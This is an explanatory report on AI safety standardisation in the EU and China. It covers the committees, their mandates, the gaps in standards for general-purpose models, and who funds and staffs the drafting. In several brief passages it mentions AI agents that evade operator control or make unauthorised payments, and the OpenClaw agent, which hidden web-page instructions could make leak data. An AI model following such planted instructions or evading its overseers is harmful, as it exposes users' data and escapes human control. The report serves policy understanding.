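The Commission addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, but told them to take ETSI's work into account, where appropriate, in three places: the cybersecurity standard and the security aspects of the other nine areas, any specifications for particular sectors, and the testing and validation of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC must try to set up suitable cooperation with ETSI and must tell the Commission in their regular reports how they have used its work.

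TC SAI therefore influences the standards the Commission requested through JTC 21. A company that follows a TC SAI specification may well make its product more secure, but it gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission cites that specification or a JTC 21 standard that adopts its content. SC 42 and SC 27 divide the work similarly at the international level, but nobody there can demand a report on whether they cooperate.

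WG 5's standard will not be the only way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can satisfy them by meeting the conditions in that law. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore serve part of the purpose of WG 5's standard.

JTC 21's drafts also keep security and safety separate. A weakness in an AI system counts as a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm to people. For example, a flaw that lets a thief copy a provider's model is a security problem, but the provider's risk management needs to address it only if it could harm someone's health or rights.

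### What JTC 21 means by safety

JTC 21 bases its idea of safety on the AI Act's phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on logging, defines safety as protection from harm caused by the use of the system, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts as harm only if it can lead to one of these.

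This definition of harm is much wider than the one in functional safety. It includes economic interference with a person's rights, whether or not the person knows about it. If a company's spending agent pays refunds more slowly to customers with foreign names, it has probably harmed them. If the agent wastes €10,000 of the company's money on hotel rooms that nobody needs, it has not harmed anyone in this sense.

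It also gives engineers decisions that go beyond engineering. The European Ombudsman has noted that CEN and CENELEC will have to make broad discretionary choices, as well as technical ones, about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. The hardest of these choices is how much risk is acceptable. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. WG 2 has thus left the decision to each provider, and SC 42's horizontal standards also leave it open.

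The protections depend on what an AI system is used for. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification, or if it forms part of certain regulated products and people's safety depends on it. The Digital Omnibus tied the second category more closely to purpose by excluding systems used solely for convenience or automation, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Neither test depends on how capable the underlying model is, so the most capable model, sold as a general assistant, may fall under none of the ten areas of the request, while a small model that ranks job applicants can fall under all of them.

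This approach works well when the danger comes from how a system is used. Once a committee knows that a system will rank job applicants, it can work out who might suffer, what a mistake would look like and who should be able to overrule the system. It couldn't learn any of this from a capability test score. The approach works less well for a model that can help with biological weapons or evade its operator's control, because those dangers don't come from the model's intended purpose. The Act does make providers consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in their risk management, but only if their system is already high-risk for some other reason.

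### General-purpose models outside the high-risk category

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties on models are in a separate chapter (V), and the Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems.

A developer that offers only a general-purpose model therefore has no harmonised standard to follow for its Chapter V duties. It could adopt EN 18286 voluntarily, since the standard does not exclude other providers, and this might please its customers, but it would gain no presumption of conformity with Chapter V. The same goes for a company that sells a travel-booking agent, which would not normally be high-risk. The logging draft's requirements concern AI systems, although its definition of "provider", copied from the Act, includes developers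 of general-purpose models.

The standards can still affect a general-purpose model indirectly, through products that other companies build on it. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on such a model, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to show that the tool is accurate, robust and properly logged. It can hardly do so without help from the model's developer. Article 25 of the Act, as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components does not cover developers of open general-purpose models.

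This indirect route is useful for ordinary failures. A developer with hundreds of such customers has good reason to test for bias once and give all of them the results. The route is much less useful against dangers that come from the model itself, because a recruitment firm does not need to know whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

A developer that releases a finished system, such as a chatbot, can avoid obligations more easily. If another company turns the chatbot into a high-risk system, the original developer must normally cooperate and provide documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

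### Why there is no request for model standards yet

Under Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission is to request standards that cover, "as applicable", the main duties for general-purpose models in Chapter V. The wording on energy is firmer, since the request "shall also ask" for deliverables on the energy-efficient development of these models. The ten areas ordered in 2025 include neither the Chapter V duties nor energy-efficient development.

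The Commission has postponed standards for general-purpose AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first and would turn to standards only after feedback from its use. This could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, because a code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. There has been no public sign of a change since. When the EU amended Article 40 in July 2026, it added a duty to request more standards, but only for high-risk systems in regulated products.

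The 2030 estimate is plausible. The first standard for high-risk systems appeared 38 months after the first request. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in December 2026 and JTC 21 worked at the same speed, the first would appear in February 2030. Bertuzzi adds that technical advances could make such standards less relevant by then.

The best reason for waiting comes from the Commission's instructions to JTC 21, which require its standards to reflect the state of the art. The Commission defines this as accepted good practice, not necessarily research that is still experimental. Much of what developers know about testing models for dangerous capabilities, or about keeping agents under control, is still experimental. A committee that started now might leave those subjects out, or write down weak practices that companies could then follow to gain a presumption of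 conformity.

But the Commission ordered the high-risk standards in 2023, before the law was finished or the methods were mature. It could also order something narrower than a full set of safety requirements, such as a common format for reporting a model's test results, which would not require agreement on which results are too dangerous. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, but iTeh Standards lists the logging standard for publication on 30 May 2027. Unless JTC 21 speeds up, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or write a new one, and it could add general-purpose models then.

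## China's committees and the ministries behind them

Three committees do much of the work on China's AI standards. One covers cybersecurity and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The other two cover AI as a technology and an industry, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) backs both. All three have projects on AI safety.

| Committee | Field | Authority behind it | Secretariat | Standards it writes |
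|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC/TC260 | Cybersecurity | CAC | CESI | National |
| SAC/TC28/SC42 | AI | MIIT and SAC | CESI | National, some sector |
| MIIT/TC1 | AI | MIIT | CAICT | Sector |

SAC, the Standardization Administration of China, oversees national standards. Staff from CESI and CAICT, both institutes under MIIT, run the daily business of all three committees, including the one that the CAC guides.

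The last column matters for safety because only national standards can be mandatory. MIIT/TC1 can therefore recommend that an agent ask before it spends money, but cannot require it. The title of a standard usually indicates its origin. TC260's titles tend to begin with "Cybersecurity technology" or "Data security technology", and those of the two AI committees with "Artificial intelligence".

### TC260 and the internet regulator

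TC260 is formally one of SAC's technical committees, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an organisation under the CAC. A meeting agenda from SESEC (2026) supports this description, listing Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as the committee's chairman. The CAC therefore has its own official leading the committee while standards are being written, whereas the European Commission orders standards from bodies it does not run and checks the results afterwards.

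The rules on AI companions show how closely the CAC and TC260 work together. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate people, and TC260 planned a mandatory standard to go with them. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules in April 2026. These narrowed the scope to services offering "continuous emotional interaction" and banned virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260 then had to rework its draft standard to match. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that TC260's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027.

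The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, nine months before that date. The EU postponed duties under the AI Act partly because the standards were late, whereas the CAC let its regulation start without a standard. Companies in China are therefore legally bound before the technical details are set, and until then the regulator has more room to decide what counts as compliance.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC had slowed down on binding AI rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260 and the yearly updates of its safety framework. The CAC has since returned to binding law with the companion rules, but the argument about influence still holds because the CAC continues to leave the technical content to TC260.

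### WG9, the AI safety group

A special working group on emerging technologies, SWG-ETS, used to do most of TC260's AI work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a separate group for AI *anquan*, WG9. SESEC translates the group's subject as "AI Security", while Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, calls it the "AI Safety Working Group".

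Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* summarises the mandate of WG9, which is to study the state and direction of AI *anquan* standards, propose a system of such standards, and write them. The mandate does not distinguish between safety and security, or between an ordinary chatbot and the most capable models. WG9 could therefore start work on loss of control without a wider mandate, which no international group could do.

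WG9 first met on 31 March 2026 in Zhuhai, during a week of TC260 meetings. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs the group, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The agenda was more down to earth. The proposals for new standards covered:

- the use of large models in government
- AI companions
- the security of agents
- services that generate code
- the construction of safe training data
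- the detection of AI-generated content

Members also discussed drafts on protecting minors and on grading the security of AI applications. No title on the agenda mentions dangerous capabilities or loss of control, though a standard on agents could cover the latter.

Four days later TC260 published its six AI priorities for 2026: grading the security of AI applications, assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is, AI companions, agent safety, guardrails (software that filters what goes into and comes out of a model), and data and personal information security. The priorities differ a lot in what they could require. A company could score well on a maturity assessment without changing its product, because the assessment covers how the company organises itself, whereas a guardrails standard could set a test that the product fails.

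More than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the group's second plenary, held in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May (Trivium China, *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026). At the third, on 18 July, members worked on key national standards and on security rules for using AI in several industries. Standards in six areas were about to go out for public comment, according to 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026).

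TC260 also publishes documents that are quicker to write than standards. In the spring it released a 90-page report on agents, which sorts 11 threats by agent function (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting). The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, with a basic security framework first on the list. In September the committee issued the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document rather than a standard. The CAC guided that work too, and the CAC's data and technology centre helped write the text, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

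The data security group, WG8, also handles some of TC260's AI work. It has proposals on how agents process data and on the personal information of people who use AI. For example, WG8 covers how an agent stores a customer's passport number, while WG9 is more likely to cover an agent that buys the wrong ticket. If a stolen passport number leads to a wrong purchase, the two groups will have to agree on what each of their texts covers.

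### SAC/SC42, the mirror committee

SAC/TC28 covers information technology and mirrors ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its AI subcommittee has the same number as its international counterpart, SC 42, and is usually called SAC/SC42. It is part of China's link to the Geneva committees, where more than 100 of its experts have registered. MIIT administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

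SAC/SC42's main guiding document is the set of guidelines that MIIT issued in 2024 with the CAC, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and the state planning agency. *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) listed SAC first among its issuers, but the 2024 guidelines list MIIT first. The first agency named on a Chinese policy document has usually led the work, so the lead seems to have passed from the standards agency to the industry ministry.

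The 2024 guidelines divide AI standards into seven branches, the last of which is safety and governance. The safety half covers the whole life of a system and includes the security of data, algorithms and models, testing, safety labels and the marking of AI-generated content. The governance half covers robustness, reliability, traceability, ethics reviews, fairness and explainability. The guidelines assign neither half to a committee. TC260 could claim most of the first and SAC/SC42 most of the second, but robustness against deliberate attack would fit in both.

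SAC/SC42's scope includes risk management, trustworthiness and governance. In July 2025 it had 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Twelve of them were set up in 2024: ten for industrial applications, one for test benchmarks and one for developing the AI industry in the regions. Safety was already part of the trustworthy AI group's work, but the new groups were for other subjects.

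That group had developed 14 standards by July 2025, including association standards and those still in progress. The most substantial is GB/T 46347, a recommended national standard on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks, published in October 2025. Its description of the process comes from ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, but it adds its own model for grading risks and a quantitative method for calculating a product's level of risk. Developers, users and outside assessors can apply it. This goes further than the European draft on risk management, which leaves the criteria to the provider, although recommended standards are voluntary.

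The group's next big project is a national standard on the risks of generative AI. China also leads the work on an ISO/IEC specification on the same subject, TS 25568, and the main drafters of the Chinese proposal, from Alibaba Cloud, contribute to both. They plan to keep the international framework but rewrite so much of its technical content for Chinese conditions that the result would not count even as a modified adoption. Many of the experts wanted to publish the Chinese version before the international one was finished, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). A foreign developer that followed TS 25568 in full could therefore still need to do more for its product to meet the Chinese standard.

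Members of the trustworthy AI group have a different idea of governance from the one that prevails at TC260. Many at the July 2025 meeting thought the law should set the limits and leave the rest to industry self-discipline. Members also discussed moving from complying with administrative demands to building their own trust mechanisms.

SAC/SC42's group on models and algorithms wrote three national standards on large models, GB/T 45288, which cover general requirements, evaluation methods and service maturity. They support two of the regulations under which the CAC oversees generated content. CESI presents them as China's first national framework for evaluating large models, meant to ensure that performance, safety and service all comply with the law. The same group has been working on guidance for evaluating the alignment of language models, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people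 want from them. The trustworthy AI group also lists this project.

SAC/SC42's three tasks for 2026 are to use AI in manufacturing, make Chinese AI software and chips work together, and take part in international standards. Safety appears only under the third, as leadership on the risks of generative AI. This order matches MIIT's priorities. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* reports that a ministry official opened the week by asking for "rapid, superior, and robust" standards that help industry develop.

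### MIIT's own committee

In December 2024 MIIT set up another AI committee, MIIT/TC1, which writes sector standards. The ministry already administered TC28, but it probably wanted more control, because sector standards need MIIT's approval while national standards also involve SAC. MIIT/TC1 had issued 23 sector standards by April 2026, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*.

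MIIT/TC1's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, gave the committee five fields: common foundations such as terms and tests, data and hardware, models, operation and management, and safety governance. The fifth field includes risk prevention, ethics, data security and information security. TC260, the CAC's committee, already covered data security and information security, so the two committees' work overlapped before MIIT/TC1 had held a meeting.

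The committee has eight working groups, and its secretary-general names safety governance as one of its main areas, along with robots, the evaluation of large models and the question of which companies count as part of the AI industry. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records that MIIT/TC1 has started a project on general security requirements for agents. In March 2026 MIIT asked for comments on 121 proposed sector standards, in a notice that appears in 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). The standard in the notice's headline covers the security of applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools.

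MIIT/TC1's main advantage is that its secretariat, CAICT, can run tests. CAICT has a testbed that checks AI agents' protocols, performance, cooperation and security. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that CAICT also used a sector standard on robots for a first round of tests, which six companies completed before the ministry had published the final text. If the committee wrote a safety standard, a laboratory would be ready to apply it. The weakness is that the same institute would help write the requirement, run the test and perhaps sell the test.

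Two other organisations contribute to the committee's work. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) connects companies with MIIT and has its own safety commitments for agents, which 13 companies signed in February 2026. TC602, a technical committee of the China Communications Standards Association, researches subjects that are not ready for a standard. Ideas developed there can become MIIT/TC1 standards once they are mature.

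### Who coordinates

The National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group has the widest coordinating role. It develops the overall system of AI standards, helps carry out related policies, and coordinates what national AI standards contain and who is responsible for them. If TC260 and SAC/SC42 both proposed a national standard on testing language models, the General Group would be the natural body to ask which should write it.

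The General Group's duty to coordinate concerns national standards, so a sector standard from MIIT/TC1 may fall outside it, even though the list of AI standards that the group keeps with SAC/SC42 includes sector standards. The group also works closely with SAC/SC42, according to SESEC, so TC260 might not see it as neutral in a dispute between the two committees. WG9's mandate complicates matters further, because it includes designing a separate system of safety standards, when the safety branch of the 2024 guidelines is already such a system, at least in outline.

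Coordination probably depends more on people who work across the committees than on rules. CESI runs the secretariats of both TC260 and SAC/SC42, so its staff can see when two drafts conflict. The secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, who comes from CAICT, is also a vice-chair of WG9. In April 2026 CESI held a symposium on international AI standards with CAICT, large companies and officials from MIIT, the market regulator and the commerce ministry, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). SESEC does not list the CAC among the authorities.

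The rivalry persists despite these links. SESEC expects MIIT/TC1 and SAC/SC42 to interact more and possibly to compete, and by April 2026 it described an intensifying standards race within China. The two institutes behind the committees, CESI and CAICT, also have overlapping ambitions. When MIIT and nine other bodies issued rules on the ethics review of AI projects that month, both institutes announced plans for supporting standards on subjects such as risk assessment and the skills reviewers need. They may split the topics, but each would gain by becoming the authority on ethics reviews.

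### One agent, five projects

For the developer of the agent that books travel and pays with a company card, this division means that a different project covers each question below. The projects belong to five groups under three committees.

| Question about the agent | Project | Group |
|---|---|---|
| When must a person approve a risky action? | Basic security requirements for agent applications (mandatory, in preparation) | TC260, WG9 |
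| What customer data may it store in its memory? | Security requirements for data processing by agents | TC260, WG8 |
| How does it call the payment tool? | Guidance on connecting agents | SAC/SC42 |
| Which permissions does the operating system give it? | Guidance on permission management | TC28, WG 30 |
| How secure must it be in general? | General security requirements for agents | MIIT/TC1 |

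Part of this is a sensible division of labour. The people who know how an operating system grants permissions work for phone makers and software firms, and are more likely to attend WG 30 than a cybersecurity meeting. But the first and last rows cover much the same subjects, and WG9's draft also deals with system permissions.

The CAC proposed WG9's standard as a mandatory one, so if the documents conflicted, the other texts would formally have to fit around it. But the timing favours the other texts. In the spring of 2026, WG9's members were still arguing about what an "intelligent agent" is and whether binding rules would come too early. By June, SAC had already presented the guidance on connecting agents at a press conference. Companies build on the documents that exist, and a later safety requirement that forces them to redesign their products will meet more resistance.

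Duplication does less harm in an emergency, when speed matters more than consistency. Early in 2026 an agent program called OpenClaw spread rapidly among Chinese users. MIIT's vulnerability database warned of security risks on 5 February, and in mid-March CNCERT, the emergency response centre under the CAC, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the program leak data. TC260 then drafted a practice guide that runs from installing the program to removing it. Meanwhile the AIIA collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their security. Neither ministry waited for the other, and a user who missed one warning could see the next. Duplication is more of a problem in standards, because a developer has to satisfy four definitions if four committees define an "agent" differently.

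### A cybersecurity home for AI safety

AI Safety in China described the creation of WG9 as a sign that safety was becoming a higher priority within TC260 and that national standards might come faster. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, later joined WG9 and so has a stake in the group's importance, but the pace of the work supports its forecast. WG9 held three plenaries in less than four months, which the old group would hardly have managed because it also had to cover quantum computing.

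Some of this speed has other causes, though. The CAC needed a standard for its companion rules, and OpenClaw had made the public worry about agents. Both projects would probably have gone ahead in the old group, but with fewer meetings.

The less hopeful reading is that a cybersecurity committee will treat AI safety as a matter of leaks, attacks and forbidden content. The record so far gives this some support. AI Safety in China found that the country's first national standards on AI security, which appeared in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than the emerging risks of the most capable models. The 90-page report on agents is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene, which would help against loss of control, but it includes them as part of a programme on operational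 security.

The committees outside cybersecurity mostly don't look further ahead either, which suggests that cybersecurity isn't the cause. SAC/SC42 has made a start with its project on alignment, but its new groups focus on industry. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that range, and its first results of the year were about agents on phones and other devices.

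TC260 also considers risks beyond attacks and leaks. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of five principles. The preface warns that models have begun to improve themselves, and that the speed and direction of this progress might exceed what humans can foresee and control. A few days before the framework's release, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Even so, the two bodies' draft standards rarely address these risks.

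A simpler explanation for the gap is that the CAC first asks for standards on products that millions of people already use, such as AI companions and agents on phones. Basing the work in cybersecurity may even help later with agents that evade their operators, since security engineers are used to clever opponents. They can help less with dangerous knowledge, because judging a model's advice about a pathogen requires biologists.

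WG9's plan for a system of standards will be better evidence of what the group will work on than its name or address. TC260 published a first version in January 2025, before the group existed, and *AI Safety in China* expected a revision to be among WG9's first tasks. If the revised plan includes a project on testing for dangerous capabilities, the group would have a reason to bring in those biologists.

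## Who sits on the committees and who pays for their time

European standards bodies do not pay the experts who draft for them, so a biologist who wanted to help write a standard on dangerous capabilities would need somebody else to pay for the hours. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels too, and joining a national body costs a membership fee. In slides for CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) calls this model "pay to play". A company that has to follow a standard to sell its products can earn back what it spends on drafting, whereas a union or a charity needs outside funding.

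### Counting JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, the committee that drafts Europe's AI standards. Their code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity and employer.

*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, is the most detailed public attempt to count the people involved in JTC21. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society.

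More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. But most of the European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count covers at most about 70% of the experts, since the European Commission puts their number at more than 200, and it relies on what people say about themselves online. It may overstate the share of consultants, who look for clients on LinkedIn and so have much more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on JTC 21, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias.

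The figures for national mirror committees are more reliable because a few national bodies publish their members. These committees have more influence on the final vote because they set the positions countries take in JTC 21. The British standards body takes part in CEN and CENELEC despite Brexit.

| Committee | People or members counted | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
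| JTC 21 (sample) | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 members | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The European Commission has given two different accounts of who sits on JTC 21. In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025, it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority. A year later, the Commission said that a questionnaire JTC 21 had sent to its members in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

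The word "independents" may explain the difference. If it includes consultants, the campaign group's sample gives much the same result, because corporations alone make up only 38% of the sample. But a consultant may be working for a corporation, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Neither count is therefore enough to establish what share of the committee is paid for by industry.

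### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing the experts' affiliations, making consultants disclose their clients, releasing minutes and working documents, and improving the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

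In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission said that it held no official statistics on who the experts worked for. JTC 21's online document platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

The two sides also disagreed about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the court had left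 open whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting to discuss which legal powers the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase civil society participation, and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

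In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is applied.

However, the decision does not show that JTC 21 is balanced. The Ombudsman can judge the Commission but has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions are not binding. If the Commission followed them and the standards bodies agreed to publish affiliations, anyone could check the disputed figures.

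### A voice without a vote

EU law gives four organisations a special role in European standardisation: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small companies. They can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, with the same rights as the other experts. They can comment when a draft goes to enquiry and at the final vote, but only the 34 national members can vote.

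Unlike other experts, the four organisations can also submit a formal opinion, favourable or not, which every national member can see while the ballot is open. The opinion doesn't count towards the result. ETUC makes very little use of this right and, in its part of the slides for CEN and CENELEC, describes it as nice to have but with "limited teeth".

The EU pays most of the costs of this work. On average it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000, ETUC €366,000 and SBS €1.65 million, but these grants cover standards of every kind. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to oversee its standards work and 14 to 17 experts on technical committees, whose subjects range from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. Before joining a project, it considers whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

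Committee work on AI standards takes a lot of time. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), one draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and one on quality management more than 1,100. At five minutes per comment, one person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to go through them all. The workload is also hard on people with better funding. ETUC reports that in March 2025 JTC 21 published a health and safety paper with advice on how experts can manage stress.

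Despite these limits, the four organisations hold some important posts. SBS convenes WG 2, which is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, with a co-chair from ANEC, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The convenor's post is the most influential of these, since a convenor can do more to shape a text than many voting members can, but SBS, which holds it, represents businesses.

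A consumer group has to persuade national committees to win their votes, and ETUC points out that it does not have 34 experts to send to them. ANEC has begun preparing a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries to join their national AI committees. It set up the task force with money from the European AI & Society Fund, a charitable fund.

People who don't belong to a standards body can still comment during the public enquiry if they come from a CEN and CENELEC member country. The draft is complete by then, so a good comment can correct a clause but will rarely change the document's overall approach.

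### How paid time becomes influence

Drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and it will have less to change if the standard stays close to that policy.

Suppose a working group needs a clause on AI agents that spend money. A large developer sends in four pages from its own manual, under which staff review unauthorised payments once a month. A consumer group thinks the agent should stop after the first such payment, but has nobody free to write the alternative. The working group will probably edit the developer's four pages, and the developer will already comply with the resulting clause, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

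Few people write the standards, even on a large committee. An anonymous officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. This is only one person's estimate, but it is plausible given the workload. A count of members therefore probably understates the influence of companies that can pay an expert to follow a draft for years.

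A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case in which an expert from one country defended a comment by an expert from another, and both worked for the same company. Voting by country is meant to collect separate national views, which works less well when one employer helps form several of them.

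Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require them to present the position their national committee has agreed. Their influence comes earlier, when the committee is forming its position and they are among the few members who have read everything.

These advantages don't guarantee success. According to an expert who sits on both JTC 21 and SC 42, large American companies pushed for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The editor of that standard in SC 42 came from Microsoft and also edited the matching project in JTC 21. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but JTC 21 decided to write its own text and use the international one only where it fitted. The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act, and a standard that the Commission will not cite is of little use to a company that wants a presumption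 of conformity. In this case the Commission was probably a stronger counterweight to industry than extra seats for civil society would have been.

### Employers and countries in SC 42

China has registered more than 100 of the roughly 800 experts in SC 42, the international AI committee. Each country has only one vote, but the experts draft the text in working groups, so a country with many experts can follow every project at once, while a small country has to choose which ones to follow.

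An expert's country is also a poor guide to who pays the expert's salary. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory described SC 42's American chair as a vice-president of Huawei's research and development arm. It found that the working groups' convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, as well as a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Convenors decide when a working group has reached consensus, so they have more influence than ordinary members.

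Companies also supply many of the editors. JTC 21's project overview named an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors represented corporations. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said SC 42 was almost entirely controlled by large technology companies, but there is no recent count to confirm this.

The same sources blamed lobbying for the many ISO/IEC standards that contain recommendations instead of requirements. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said on the record that many stakeholders preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

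The four organisations with special rights in Europe have no automatic place in ISO. ETUC has liaison status with SC 42, but Dornier estimated that a group would have to double its resources to take part at both the European and international levels. In April 2025 SC 42 discussed a Canadian paper on making participation easier, and it then surveyed its members on how they bring in and keep new experts.

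### Who leads in China

Public institutions hold all five leading posts in WG9, the AI safety group of China's cybersecurity committee. AI Safety in China lists them.

| Post | Person | Institution | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory that builds its own models |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT | Internet regulator (CAC) |
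| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | Industry ministry (MIIT) |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security (the police) |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Widely reported to belong to the Ministry of State Security |

Each of the main authorities that police AI *anquan* thus has someone in the group's leadership. In JTC 21, by contrast, the Commission's officials observe and advise but do not draft or vote. A company that dislikes a draft in WG9 may have to argue with an institute whose parent ministry will later enforce the standard. This should make it harder for companies to weaken a requirement that the authorities want, but it does not protect one that only outside researchers want.

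WG9 had 89 member organisations at its launch, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. SESEC sees their presence as a sign of growing international engagement. As members, these companies can follow the drafts and argue their case early, which is valuable when a text may become mandatory.

Companies still do much of the drafting. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that also sells AI services, leads the work on the mandatory standard for agents. Companies probably take part for the same reasons as in Europe, since they gain from writing a standard they will have to follow. The dispute in WG9 over binding rules for agents suggests that commercial concerns persist even with regulators in charge.

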